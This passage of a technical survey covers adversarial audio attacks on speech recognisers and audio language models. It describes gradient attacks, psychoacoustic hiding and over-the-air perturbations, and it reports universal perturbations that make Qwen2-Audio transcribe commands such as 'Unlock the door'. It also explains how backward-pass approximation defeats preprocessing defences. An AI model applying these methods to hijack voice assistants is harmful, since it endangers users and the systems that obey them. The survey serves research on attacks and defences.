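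Esmaeilpour and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this experiment, later wrote that rebuilding audio from an adversarial spectrogram is not technically difficult. That is reasonable for an STFT if the attacker has kept the original phases, but for mel spectrograms it conflicts with what the earlier paper reported.

### Differentiating back to the waveform

*End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification* (Prinz and Flexer, 2020) avoids the problem by perturbing the waveform itself. Any list of samples is a sound, so any array the front end computes from it is consistent. Prinz and Flexer built the front end with PyTorch's audio library, so they could carry the gradient back through the decibel scale, the 100 mel bands and the STFT.

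The network distinguished twelve classes, including accordion, gong and male singing. Prinz and Flexer trained it on 599 recordings and attacked it on another 200. Most of the recordings contained a single instrument or voice, which makes an added sound harder to hide than in a full song.

They compared four attacks. The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent were designed only to make the model's answer wrong. The other two were designed to make the model name a randomly chosen instrument. Both adapted the method of Carlini and Wagner, which minimises the size of the perturbation together with the model's loss for the target. One measured the perturbation's size by its squared samples, and the other compared the spectrograms of the original and altered sounds at six frame lengths, from 64 to 2,048 samples. The table gives the results for settings in which each attack succeeded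 on at least 150 or 180 of the 200 recordings.

| Added to the recording | Average SNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | 0.835 |
| white noise | 42.2 dB | 0.79 |
| targeted, squared samples | 43.0 dB | 0.094 |
| targeted, spectrogram comparison | 39.5 dB | 0.024 |
| projected gradient descent | 40.1 dB | 0.171 |
| projected gradient descent, larger limit | 16.5 dB | 0.026 |
| fast gradient sign | −7.7 dB | 0.250 |

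White noise cost the network less than five percentage points, while a slightly quieter targeted perturbation reduced its accuracy to 0.094. Always answering "gong", the most common class, would have scored 0.125. The damage therefore came from the pattern of the perturbation and not from its loudness. This is the comparison that the experiment by Koerich and colleagues lacked. (The SNRs for the attacks are averages over successful examples only.)

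The fast gradient sign method did badly, leaving the accuracy at 0.250 even with perturbations that had about six times the power of the recordings. As with DeepSpeech, a single large step goes far beyond the region where the gradient accurately predicts how the loss changes.

According to Prinz and Flexer, perturbations at around 40 dB are hardly audible or resemble quiet high-frequency noise. They published examples but no listening test. They also report slightly higher SNRs and much larger drops in accuracy than Kereliuk and colleagues, but this doesn't show that working on the waveform is better. The earlier attack usually required the network to be 90% confident in its wrong answer, while Prinz and Flexer's quiet perturbations produced an average confidence of about 50%. The two studies also used different tasks and networks.

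### Editing features and resynthesising speech

A neural vocoder, a network that generates speech from a spectrogram or similar features, is another way to turn an array back into sound. The attacker edits the vocoder's input, generates a waveform, feeds it to the victim model and backpropagates through both networks. The vocoder always produces a real waveform, but that waveform may not sound like the original.

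Huang and Toda (2026), in *Attacking UTMOS*, tested this on a network that predicts how listeners will rate speech from 1 to 5. They tried to lower the predicted rating without making the speech sound worse, by changing either the waveform, a mel spectrogram fed to the vocoder HiFi-GAN, or the internal code of EnCodec, a neural audio compressor. Fourteen people then rated ten samples from each version.

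| Version | Predicted rating | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|
| original | 4.30 | 4.46 |
| random noise | 2.51 | 2.01 |
| waveform, gentler attack | 3.12 | 3.61 |
| waveform, stronger attack | 1.50 | 2.69 |
| mel and vocoder, gentler attack | 2.16 | 2.24 |
| mel and vocoder, stronger attack | 1.35 | 1.96 |
| EnCodec, gentler attack | 2.01 | 3.50 |
| EnCodec, stronger attack | 1.36 | 3.11 |

With the gentler mel attack, UTMOS predicted a rating of 2.16, close to the listeners' 2.24, so the attack had mostly ruined the speech instead of fooling the model. Huang and Toda had thought that HiFi-GAN, trained on clean speech, might turn even a heavily altered spectrogram into clean speech, but the listeners' ratings show that it did not. EnCodec preserved the quality much better, perhaps because its code doesn't have to follow the structure of a mel spectrogram. Listeners still rated the result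 well below the original.

A vocoder attack on speech recognition has been far more successful. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, edit the features of WavLM, a network trained on unlabelled speech, instead of a mel spectrogram. If $F$ is WavLM and $V$ is a HiFi-GAN vocoder, the altered recording is

$$x' = V\bigl(F(x) + \delta\bigr), \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert \le 0.1\,\lVert F(x)\rVert$$

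Over 50 steps, the attack makes the correct transcript less probable for Whisper-small, without aiming for a particular phrase in its place. It also penalises abrupt changes in the features between frames and too much energy above 6,000 Hz.

On English speech, the attack raised Whisper-small's WER from 4.75% to 75.43%. Without the term that attacks the recogniser, the resynthesised speech had a WER of only 6.6%, so the vocoder caused very little of the increase. The same recordings raised the WER of recognisers whose gradients the attack never used, to 52.96% for Whisper-large and 39.80% for a recogniser built on HuBERT, a different speech network. In a small test with 100 sentences played through a loudspeaker and recorded by smartphones, the WER was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for clean speech played the same way.

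SNR is little use for judging such an attack, because a vocoder generates a new waveform with its own phases. Liao and colleagues report that the altered speech had predicted quality scores close to those of the clean speech, including a UTMOS score of 3.59 against 3.76. This is weak evidence, since Huang and Toda could damage speech badly while keeping its UTMOS score high. Better evidence comes from ten volunteers, who judged 86% of pairs of clean and altered recordings indistinguishable and transcribed the altered speech with a WER of 5.47%.

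### When an array-level result applies to real sound

If an attacker can give the array directly to the model, it doesn't matter whether any sound corresponds to it. Esmaeilpour and colleagues describe a case where the attacker has full access to the system and submits spectrograms instead of audio. In that case, array-level results measure the threat directly.

If the system accepts only audio, an adversarial array shows that the network after the front end has a weakness, but not that a sound can exploit it. To test that, a researcher has to rebuild audio from the edited array, save it, and run it through the system's own front end, which will compute a somewhat different array. Clean audio rebuilt in the same way has to keep its correct label, because otherwise the reconstruction may have caused the error. Ordinary noise of the same strength has to do much less damage, and listeners have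 to compare the adversarial audio with the original recording.

A proof that a model is robust carries over from arrays to sounds more easily than an attack does. If no array within a certain distance of the original changes the model's answer, then no sound whose array lies within that distance can change it either, because the proof already covers every consistent array in that range. But adding a quiet sound can move the array further than the proof covers. For instance, a guarantee for changes of up to 2.5 dB per cell would not cover the faint oscillation that raised a quiet band by 3.5 dB in the earlier example.

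## Measured attacks that follow the gradient back to the waveform

Several later attacks that change the waveform directly build on the one that Carlini and Wagner published in 2018.

### The attack on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech, which computes MFCCs for 50 frames per second and passes them to a recurrent network. The network processes the frames in order, carrying information forward from earlier ones, and for each frame it outputs a probability for every letter, for a space and for a "blank" symbol. To turn a symbol sequence into text, the software merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" becomes "abb". Many sequences can give the same phrase, and the usual loss for such networks, the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, is the negative logarithm of their total probability.

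Ideally, the attacker would look for the quietest perturbation $\delta$ that turns the transcript into the target phrase $t$. But a transcript either matches the target or doesn't, so this condition has no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore used the CTC loss $\ell$ and solved

$$\min_\delta\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\,\ell(x+\delta,\,t) \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

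The constant $c$ sets how much the transcript matters compared with the perturbation's size. The bound $\tau$ limits the perturbation's peak level relative to the recording. Each time the attack succeeded, the researchers lowered $\tau$ and tried again, until they could no longer find a solution. They minimised the perturbation's sum of squares rather than its peak because an optimiser that works directly on the peak often oscillates around a solution.

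They took the first 100 test recordings of Common Voice, a public speech collection, and chose ten wrong transcripts at random for each. The attack produced all 1,000 transcripts exactly. The mean distortion was −31 dB, so the perturbation's peak was about a thirty-fifth of the recording's, and 95% of the values fell between −15 and −45 dB. Each extra character in the target added about 0.1 dB of distortion. Generating one example took about an hour on a single graphics card of the time.

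Variants of the attack needed quite different amounts of distortion.

| Task | Mean distortion |
|---|---|
| Turn speech into a chosen phrase | −31 dB |
| The same, with a refined loss | −38 dB |
| Turn classical music into a chosen phrase | −20 dB |
| Produce 50 characters per second | −18 dB |
| Turn speech into an empty transcript | below −45 dB |

The refined loss stops pushing on characters that are already correct. This improved the result by 7 dB, but it worked reliably only when the software picked the most probable symbol in each frame. With beam search, which compares many candidate phrases, the transcript often came close to the target without matching it.

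Suppressing speech was the easiest task. Carlini and Wagner think this partly explains why longer recordings are easier to attack, since the attacker can silence the sounds that don't fit the target and keep the ones that do. With a short recording, the attacker has to create more of the characters from nothing.

### Why one gradient step was not enough

In the example that Carlini and Wagner plot, the transcript matches the attacker's target only once the loss falls below about 10. Repeated steps brought the loss that low, but with a single step along the gradient's sign, it levelled off well above that.

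The front end explains part of this. Suppose one frequency of one frame contains an oscillation, and the perturbation adds another at the same frequency. Based on the gradient, the log energy should change in proportion to the added amplitude, but the actual change soon departs from this as that amplitude grows.

| Added oscillation, relative to the existing one | Predicted change | Actual change |
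|---|---|---|
| 3% as strong, in phase | +0.26 dB | +0.26 dB |
| equally strong, in phase | +8.7 dB | +6.0 dB |
| three times as strong, in phase | +26 dB | +12 dB |
| twice as strong, in opposite phase | −17 dB | 0 dB |

A perturbation at −31 dB is much weaker than the strong harmonics of a vowel, where the first row applies. In pauses and at high frequencies, the recording can be 50 dB or more below its loudest parts, so the perturbation may be stronger than the original sound. When it is, the gradient computed at the start gives the wrong effect size and the wrong phase to aim for. An iterative attack recomputes the energies and phases after each step.

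The network after the front end is curved too, and the experiment did not measure the two contributions separately.

The number of gradient steps an attack needs also depends on its goal. To produce a chosen transcript, DeepSpeech must output suitable symbols in every frame at once, and a three-second recording has 150 frames. A single step can be enough to make the transcript wrong, since that takes only one error.

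### Hiding the perturbation under the speech

A limit on the peak is the same at every moment and frequency, but a listener's sensitivity to added sound varies. A loud sound can make quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. MP3 compression uses masking to discard details that listeners are unlikely to miss. A masking threshold can be calculated from the original recording. It is the level at each time and frequency below which a listener should not notice an added sound.

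Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) applied such thresholds to an attack on Kaldi in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*. Their version of Kaldi took the log power spectrum as input, without a mel filterbank. They worked out the derivative of each preprocessing step and added the steps to the network as extra layers. During the backward pass, they multiplied the gradient at each STFT cell by factors between 0 and 1, which let cells with plenty of room below the threshold change freely and prevented further change in cells already over it.

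They varied how far the perturbation was allowed to exceed the threshold. In the table, the WER compares Kaldi's output with the attacker's phrase, so a low value means a successful attack. It can exceed 100% because Kaldi sometimes adds words. The last column shows how far the perturbation actually exceeded the threshold on average.

| Permitted excess | WER against the target | Average excess |
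|---|---|---|
| no limit | 2.1% | 10.1 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB |
| 30 dB | 16.4% | 5.9 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.7% | 4.7 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB |

Strict limits therefore made the attack far less accurate. Even when no excess was permitted, the perturbation exceeded the threshold by 3.1 dB on average, partly because a change to one frequency bin spills into its neighbours, which is the consistency problem again. Doubling the number of iterations at the 40 dB setting cut the WER to 5.0% and raised the average excess to 7.5 dB. Listeners who transcribed the altered recordings never heard the hidden phrases.

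Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, instead put the threshold into the objective:

$$\min_\delta\ \ell(x+\delta,\,t) + \alpha\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\bigl(p_k(\delta) - T_k(x),\,0\bigr)$$

Here $p_k(\delta)$ is the perturbation's level in decibels in bin $k$ of a frame, $T_k(x)$ is the masking threshold of the original recording, and $K$ is the number of bins. Where the perturbation is below the threshold, it adds nothing to the penalty, whatever its absolute level. The gradient now reaches the waveform along two paths, one through the recogniser's front end and one through a separate STFT with longer frames of 2,048 samples.

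Minimising both terms from the start was difficult, so Qin and colleagues first found a small perturbation that produced the target phrase, much as Carlini and Wagner had done. They then removed the peak limit and pushed the perturbation under the threshold, raising $\alpha$ while the attack still succeeded and lowering it when the attack failed.

The attacks targeted Lingvo, a Google recogniser that takes filterbank features. All 1,000 produced the chosen sentence exactly. The flexible weight helps explain why this method avoided the losses seen with Kaldi, since the penalty's weight falls whenever the attack risks losing the phrase. To test whether listeners noticed the perturbation, the study recruited 80 people online, who wore headphones and could replay each clip.

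| Judgement | Original recording | With masking | Carlini and Wagner's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains some noise, heard alone | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Identical to the original, heard side by side | 85% | 76% | 24% |

The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. In a third test, listeners judged which of two clips sounded more natural. They chose the original over the masked version 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Someone who hears only the altered recording will rarely suspect anything, but careful comparison with the original can reveal the change.

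### Playing the sound through the air

Carlini and Wagner report that the DeepSpeech examples worked as files but failed when played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone. Adding even a little random noise to the file stopped DeepSpeech from producing the chosen transcript. Optimising the perturbation to withstand noise at −30 dB made it about 10 dB louder, and optimising it to survive MP3 compression made it about 15 dB louder.

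A loudspeaker plays the speech and the perturbation together, so a simple delay doesn't weaken the attack. But echoes that last longer than a frame carry energy into later frames and change their spectra. Room and microphone noise also fills the quiet cells, where a faint perturbation changes the logarithm most.

The effect of a room is easy to include in the gradient. The room's impulse response $h$ is what a microphone records after a very short click, including all the echoes. The microphone receives the convolution $h * x$, in which every output sample is a weighted sum of earlier input samples. This convolution is multiplication by another fixed matrix, so the backward pass multiplies by the transpose, which sends the gradient at each moment back to all the earlier samples whose echoes arrive then.

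An attacker doesn't usually know the exact room, but can average over many. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, did this for DeepSpeech with 615 recorded impulse responses:

$$\min_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_{h,w}\Bigl[\ell\bigl(h * (x + B\delta) + w,\ t\bigr)\Bigr] + \mu\lVert\delta\rVert$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random rooms $h$ and random noise $w$. The filter $B$ restricts the perturbation to frequencies from 1,000 to 4,000 Hz, which ordinary loudspeakers and microphones reproduce well. The weight $\mu$ applies to the perturbation's size.

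They hid three phrases in two four-second music clips, a Bach cello suite and a pop song. They played each result ten times in a meeting room, from a loudspeaker about half a metre from the microphone, and sent it by FM radio to a portable receiver. For all six combinations of phrase and clip, they found a perturbation that worked every time, both over the loudspeaker and by radio. The SNRs ranged from 13.4 dB down to 0.2 dB, at which the perturbation is about as strong as the music. Accepting a 50% success rate allowed SNRs 0.4 to 6.1 dB higher.

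Yakura and Sakuma removed ingredients one or two at a time for the phrase "hello world" to see which mattered. The only incomplete combination that still worked used the filter and the noise without the room modelling. Its SNRs were −4.2 dB for Bach and −3.8 dB for the pop song, against 9.3 and 11.8 dB for the full method. Modelling the rooms therefore made the perturbation roughly 14 to 16 dB quieter.

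Between 32% and 56% of listeners noticed something abnormal in these clips, and some compared it to a bad phone connection. No listener could write down the hidden phrase. When shown a list of eight possible phrases, at most 8% picked the right one for any clip. The sample is small because testing one combination took more than 18 hours of playback, so the experiment shows that such an attack is possible in a quiet room but gives little indication of how often it would work elsewhere.

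Combining inaudibility with robustness is much harder. Qin and colleagues tested 100 examples in simulated rooms not used in their optimisation. Carlini and Wagner's method and the Qin team's own masked version both failed on every example. Training on 1,000 other simulated rooms raised the success rate to 63%, but listeners then heard noise in every example. Adding the masking penalty lowered the success rate to 50%, and listeners still heard noise 83% of the time, compared with 6% for clean recordings. These examples did not work reliably when played through real air.

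An attacker who only wants to cause errors has an easier task. In 2026, the vocoder-based attack of Liao and colleagues still caused very high error rates when played through a loudspeaker to smartphones. They recorded indoors at a fixed volume, with the phone facing the loudspeaker.

### Whisper and models built on its encoder

Whisper, like the older recognisers, is easy to disrupt for someone who has its gradients. Liao and colleagues ran several existing attacks on Whisper-small for comparison with their own. Projected gradient descent on the waveform raised the model's WER from about 5% to 61%, and two refinements that smooth the gradient over several steps or nearby points raised it to 78% and 79%. The most effective attack placed a short sound before the speech, which made Whisper omit almost every word and raised the WER to 99.5%. The researchers allowed any attack strength that kept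 predicted speech quality at 2.5 or more on scales that run to 5, so some altered recordings may have sounded clearly degraded.

Many language models that accept speech reuse Whisper's public encoder, which takes the spectrogram as input, so an attacker may have the encoder's gradients even if the language model is secret. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, tested such an attack on Qwen2-Audio, an audio language model from Alibaba that uses the encoder of Whisper large-v3. They generated speech for a command, saved the encoder's output, and looked for a perturbation that would make the encoder's output for other recordings point in the same direction as the saved output in every frame. The backward pass runs from the encoder through the log-mel front end to the waveform and doesn't involve the language model.

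They also set a harder goal than Carlini and Wagner had, which was to find a single perturbation that would work on any recording. For each of three commands, they optimised a perturbation on a collection of read speech and then added it to 1,000 recordings from each of three other datasets. They counted an attack as successful when the model's transcript matched the command, ignoring punctuation and capitals.

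| Command | Average success |
|---|---|
| "Hey Qwen" (including near spellings) | 72.8% |
| "Unlock the door" | 92.6% |
| "I will delete your data" | 91.5% |

The perturbation changed no sample by more than 0.02 on the scale from −1 to 1, which is 34 dB below the loudest sample the format can store. Random noise with the same limit never succeeded. The perturbation would probably be audible in pauses, though Ziv and colleagues call it subtle. Most speech is well below the maximum level, and a single perturbation for every recording can't be tailored so that a particular recording masks it. Leaving out the language model also made the optimisation 3.7 times as fast and halved the memory it needed.

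In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attacked models that answer questions about videos with sound. They had full access to the model, changed only the sound, and counted any wrong answer as a success. As in the previous experiment, one perturbation had to work on many clips. For VideoLLaMA2, the perturbation optimized with all their losses combined made 96% of the originally correct answers on one test wrong. Attacking the audio encoder alone achieved 89%, while directly lowering the probability of the right answer achieved only 10%. The encoder therefore seems to be the weak point here as well.

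These perturbations were loud. On a version of SNR that ignores overall volume, the combined attack scored −6.2 dB, which makes the perturbation about four times as powerful as the original sound, and the encoder attack scored −1.8 dB. Hussain and colleagues nevertheless call the encoder attack's distortion low, partly because it scored well on LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity that they applied to pictures of log-mel spectrograms. But a listener would almost certainly notice an added sound as strong as the original. On Whisper, they found that errors depended mostly on the strength of the distortion, regardless of the loss used to produce it.

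Attacks on audio language models have also worked through the air. Ziv and colleagues describe 2025 research in which Vinu Sadasivan and others used full access to such models to optimise background noise that could trigger general commands or worsen the models' answers. Other researchers have altered audio to get answers that a model's safety training should prevent.

### What works without the victim's gradients

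An attacker can query the victim model repeatedly and use its output probabilities, as Alzantot and colleagues did for single words. According to Yakura and Sakuma, a later attack of this type on DeepSpeech could produce phrases of at most two words. Alternatively, the attacker can compute the perturbation on a public model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the victim.

Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, measured transfer for an attack on live speech. Their system takes the first one to four seconds of an utterance, predicts the next words with a language model, and generates noise for three seconds of speech that the speaker has not yet uttered. They needed gradients only to train the noise generator, and took them from wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser whose input is raw samples. At an SNR of 20 dB, the noise raised wav2vec 2.0's WER from 2% to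 as much as 35.6%, while white noise of the same strength changed it by at most 0.2 percentage points.

The 35.6% WER is for noise that starts without delay. Generating the noise takes about 0.6 seconds, and with delays of half a second to a second, the WER was between 11% and 21%.

The table compares transfer in this experiment with the vocoder attack of Liao and colleagues.

| Attack | Gradients from | Tested on | WER |
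|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Whisper-small | Whisper-small | 75.4% |
| Liao and colleagues | Whisper-small | Whisper-large | 53.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | Whisper-small | wav2vec 2.0 | 42.1% |
| Liao and colleagues | Whisper-small | HuBERT | 39.8% |
| Xie and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0 | wav2vec 2.0 | 35.6% |
| Xie and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | 19.1% |
| Xie and colleagues | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper-small | within 1.5 points of the clean 4% |

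Xie and colleagues suggest several reasons why their noise barely affects Whisper. Whisper takes a log-mel spectrogram as input, while the other two models take waveform samples. It was also trained on far more labelled speech, and its decoder can use the surrounding words to correct a damaged passage. But the first four rows show that attacks can transfer between these types of model, at least from Whisper to the others. The vocoder attack changes the waveform of the whole utterance far more than three seconds of noise at 20 dB does. Most of the ordinary waveform attacks they tried had little effect on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0.

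Attacks also transferred poorly between the video models. Hussain and colleagues found that a perturbation computed on one model changed fewer than 5% of another model's correct answers. However, they used their weakest loss for this comparison, and it changed only 10% of the answers even on VideoLLaMA2, where it worked best. It remains unclear how well the 96% attack would transfer. The encoder-only attack on Qwen2-Audio carried over to new speakers and accents, but it was not tested on any other model.

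In all of the successful transfers in the table, the attacker caused errors without choosing what the model would output. Making an unseen model output a chosen sentence is harder, and Xie and colleagues cite earlier research that found such attacks unlikely to transfer between real recognisers. Yakura and Sakuma describe one of the first tests on a commercial product, in 2017, when Moustapha Cissé and colleagues used recordings computed on DeepSpeech 2 to change the words that Google Voice transcribed but could not choose the new words.

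## How the front end and preprocessing defences affect robustness

A developer can change the model's front end, which an attacker has to take as it is. The developer can also process the audio before it reaches the front end, hoping to destroy the adversarial perturbation or at least force the attacker to make it louder.

### The same recogniser with different front ends

Several alternatives to the mel filterbank imitate human hearing more closely. The argument for using them as a defence is that if a model responded to sound as listeners do, only an audible change could alter its output. *Cortical Features for Defense Against Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2021) makes this argument for a front end modelled on the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound.

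Shah and Raj (2024), in *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR*, tested the idea by training the same recognisers with different front ends, all computed from the STFT. One replaces the logarithm with a cube root and the mel triangles with gammatone filters, which model the frequency response of the inner ear. Another, the difference of gammatones, subtracts a wider version of each filter from the original, so energy at neighbouring frequencies lowers a band's output, similar to suppression in the ear. For example, with weights of −0.3, 1 and −0.3, an energy of 10 in the middle band alone gives 10, but an energy of 10 in all three bands gives only 4.

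Shah and Raj then ran the masking-based attack of Qin and colleagues, which is designed to make a speech recogniser output a chosen phrase. The table shows the results for a 13-million-parameter Conformer, a type of speech network. A lower SNR means the attacker had to add more noise.

| Front end | WER on clean speech | SNR of the attack | WER against the attacker's phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| log-mel | 5.25% | 21.3 dB | 6.6% |
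| gammatone | 4.65% | 15.2 dB | 13.2% |
| log spectrum, no filterbank | 4.66% | 15.0 dB | 3.7% |
| power-normalised coefficients | 5.69% | 13.4 dB | 8.1% |
| frequency masking | 5.71% | 10.8 dB | 19.1% |
| gammatone with frequency masking | 5.02% | 10.1 dB | 7.4% |
| difference of gammatones | 5.27% | 8.6 dB | 0.0% |

Replacing log-mel input with the difference of gammatones raised the power of the attack's perturbation from about 1/135 of the speech's power to about 1/7, which listeners would almost certainly notice. The attack still produced every target phrase exactly. In a larger network, the same change lowered the SNR from 25.1 to 13.6 dB.

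The attack is slow to compute, so Shah and Raj ran it on only ten utterances, too few to rank front ends whose results are close. But the most and least robust front ends were the same under projected gradient descent without a target phrase. At every noise level, it did the least damage with the difference of gammatones and the most with log-mel input.

Some of the apparent robustness may come from gradient masking, in which a model's gradient misleads the attacker even though adversarial examples still exist nearby. This term is unrelated to auditory masking. Shah and Raj suspect gradient masking in the frequency-masking front end, which sets every bin below a calculated hearing threshold to zero. The output therefore jumps when a bin crosses the threshold, but the gradient does not reflect this jump. The attack on this front end was fairly loud and still got more words wrong than any other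 attack.

The difference of gammatones could have a milder form of the problem, because a cube root has an infinite slope at zero and the subtraction can bring a band's output to zero even in a loud passage. The attack succeeded every time, so its gradient was good enough, but an attacker with a smoother substitute might have found a quieter perturbation.

Front ends that resisted attacks did not reliably resist ordinary noise. On a benchmark of everyday noises and distortions, the Conformer's WER rose by 21.0 percentage points with the difference of gammatones and by 23.7 with log-mel input. In the larger network, the increase was slightly smaller with log-mel input (16.5 points) than with the difference of gammatones (16.9), and for Spanish it was smaller by about three points.

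Esmaeilpour and colleagues compared MFCCs, the STFT and a wavelet transform (which uses short wave shapes instead of fixed-length frames) as inputs to a sound classifier. The more accurate models were easier to fool on average, but attacks on the wavelet version took more gradient computations. But they altered the arrays directly, so the experiment doesn't show which front end is harder to attack with real audio.

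### Learned and adaptive front ends

A network can also learn its front end. In *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?*, Zhang, Wickramasinghe and colleagues (2025) distinguish learnable front ends, whose filters stay fixed after training, from adaptive ones, which keep adjusting to the incoming sound. The best-known learnable front end, LEAF, trains the centre frequency and width of each filter. According to research that Zhang and colleagues cite, training barely changes these filters from their starting values.

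Their own adaptive front end uses a small network to set the sharpness of each filter from the previous frame. It recognised 64.8% of everyday sounds, against 49.8% without the adaptation. Meng and colleagues tested their adaptive version of per-channel energy normalisation with background speech, music and sudden changes in volume. It scored 55.8% on the same kind of task, compared with 40.0% for a fixed front end and 38.5% for a learnable one.

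Neither experiment included an attack, since babble and music are not designed to fool a particular network. Training the filters for accuracy does not specifically train them to resist perturbations designed for that purpose. Both adaptive controllers are differentiable, which allowed training to adjust them. As with ordinary per-channel energy normalisation, sound in one frame also affects how the front end processes the next, and an attacker might exploit this.

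*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) tested whether adding random noise inside the front end makes networks more robust to adversarial attacks. The networks identified one of 793 words from a cochleagram, a spectrogram-like array produced by a model of the inner ear. Moderate noise gave the best resistance to attacks. Networks trained with noise were more robust even when tested without it, so the benefit did not come only from making the attacker's gradient unreliable. Leaving the noise on during the test increased robustness further.

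### Mel input compared with waveform input

The evidence on whether mel input is more robust than raw samples varies with the kind of disturbance. *Input Representation, Not Model Size or Pretraining Scale, Shapes Speaker Verification Robustness* (Topbas, Madikeri and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that decide whether two recordings come from the same person. The harshest distortion replaced each sample with +1 or −1 according to the sample's sign, which leaves speech understandable but destroys most of the waveform's shape.

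Topbas and colleagues compared three pairs of models, one with mel input and one with waveform input, under three distortions. The mel model degraded less in all nine comparisons. In the most closely matched pair, the equal error rate (the error rate at the setting where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common) rose from 1.1% to 17.1% with mel input and from 2.9% to 29.7% with waveform input. They think the mel front end discards much of the fine detail that the distortion corrupts.

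That explanation gives little reason to expect robustness against an attacker, because a perturbation that follows the gradient makes little change to details that the front end discards.

By contrast, *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) reports that projected gradient descent raised the word error rate (WER) of Whisper, which takes mel input, more than that of wav2vec 2.0, which takes samples. With no sample changed by more than 0.001 on the scale from −1 to 1, Whisper's WER rose from 5.3% to 38.5% and wav2vec 2.0's from 3.9% to 10.1%. At a limit of 0.02, they reached 95.5% and 34.1%. The two recognisers also differ in training data, decoder and the loss that the attack maximised, so the front end may have little to do with the gap. Still, the comparison shows that a recogniser that does well under fixed distortions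 can do badly under attack.

### Defences that re-encode the audio

A developer can transform the audio before it reaches the front end instead of replacing the front end. This works with an existing recogniser and needs no retraining. The transformation might compress and decompress the audio, round its samples coarsely, or convert it to a mel spectrogram and back. It should preserve the speech but may destroy a finely tuned perturbation.

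*WaveGuard* uses such transformations to detect attacks. It transcribes both the original audio $x$ and a transformed copy $g(x)$, and flags the audio as adversarial if the share of characters that differ between the two transcripts exceeds a threshold. The transcripts should be nearly identical for an ordinary recording, but transforming an adversarial one often moves its transcript back towards what the speaker said or turns it into nonsense.

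The researchers tested five transformations on 100 recordings per attack, with attackers who didn't know about the defence. Detection accuracy was 98.5% to 100% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. It was just as high for the masked perturbations of Qin and colleagues, and 95% to 100% for their version designed to survive room echoes. Accuracy was lower, at 83% to 92%, for a single perturbation meant to disrupt any recording, because it garbles the transcript without steering it to a particular phrase.

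Simple processing can also stop attacks on audio language models. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), full noise reduction defeated every adversarial sound that had been played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone, but the original files still worked 70% of the time. An attacker who knew about the processing could design the sound to withstand it, according to the paper.

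### Why hiding the gradient is weak protection

Many transformations appear to block gradient attacks because they have no useful derivative. For example, rounding 16-bit samples to 6 bits leaves 64 levels that are 1,024 apart. A sample of 3,000 becomes 3,072, and still does if the attacker raises it by 10, so the derivative is zero, as it is for any rounding step.

An attacker can treat the derivative of the rounding function as 1, which is right on average even though it is wrong for nearly every individual sample. If many samples are spread evenly between the rounding thresholds and each rises by 10, about 1% of them cross a threshold and jump by 1,024. The average output therefore rises by 10, as it would without rounding.

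In general, let $C$ be the transformation and $\hat C$ a differentiable substitute. The attacker runs the real $C$ in the forward pass and uses the substitute's Jacobian in the backward pass:

$$\nabla_x L \approx J_{\hat C}(x)^\top\, \nabla_z L(z)\Big|_{z = C(x)}$$

Researchers call this technique backward pass differentiable approximation. The simplest substitute is $\hat C(x) = x$, whose Jacobian is the identity matrix, so the gradient passes through unchanged.

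Carlini and Wagner made their attack on DeepSpeech survive MP3 compression by treating the compression as the identity when computing gradients. At each step, they compressed the altered recording, computed the loss on the result, and used the gradient at the decompressed audio as the gradient at the samples before compression. They note that individual steps were probably incorrect but that the errors averaged out. Surviving compression required about 15 dB more distortion, which makes the perturbation's peak roughly 5.6 times as high. Added to the attack's usual average of −31 dB, this would put the perturbation's peak at about a sixth of the recording's.

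Random transformations need a different remedy. If the defence adds fresh noise each time, a gradient computed for one draw may be useless for the next. The attacker can average over several draws $r_1, \dots, r_R$:

$$\nabla_x L \approx \frac1R\sum_{i=1}^{R}\nabla_x L\bigl(g_{r_i}(x)\bigr)$$

The identity function is a poor substitute for a transformation whose output differs too much from its input. A codec that rebuilds the waveform may shift its phase, and even a small shift can cancel a perturbation's effect. The attacker then needs a substitute that approximates the transformation more closely.

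Prescott and colleagues built one for neural codecs, which are networks that compress sound. The codec's encoder turns the sound into vectors and replaces each with the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook. It then encodes the remaining error with a second codebook, and so on. Choosing the nearest entry has zero derivative almost everywhere. Their attack replaces the choice with a weighted average of all entries $e_j$, in which the weight for a vector $r$ is

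$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-\lVert r - e_j\rVert^2/\tau)}{\sum_\ell \exp(-\lVert r - e_\ell\rVert^2/\tau)}$$

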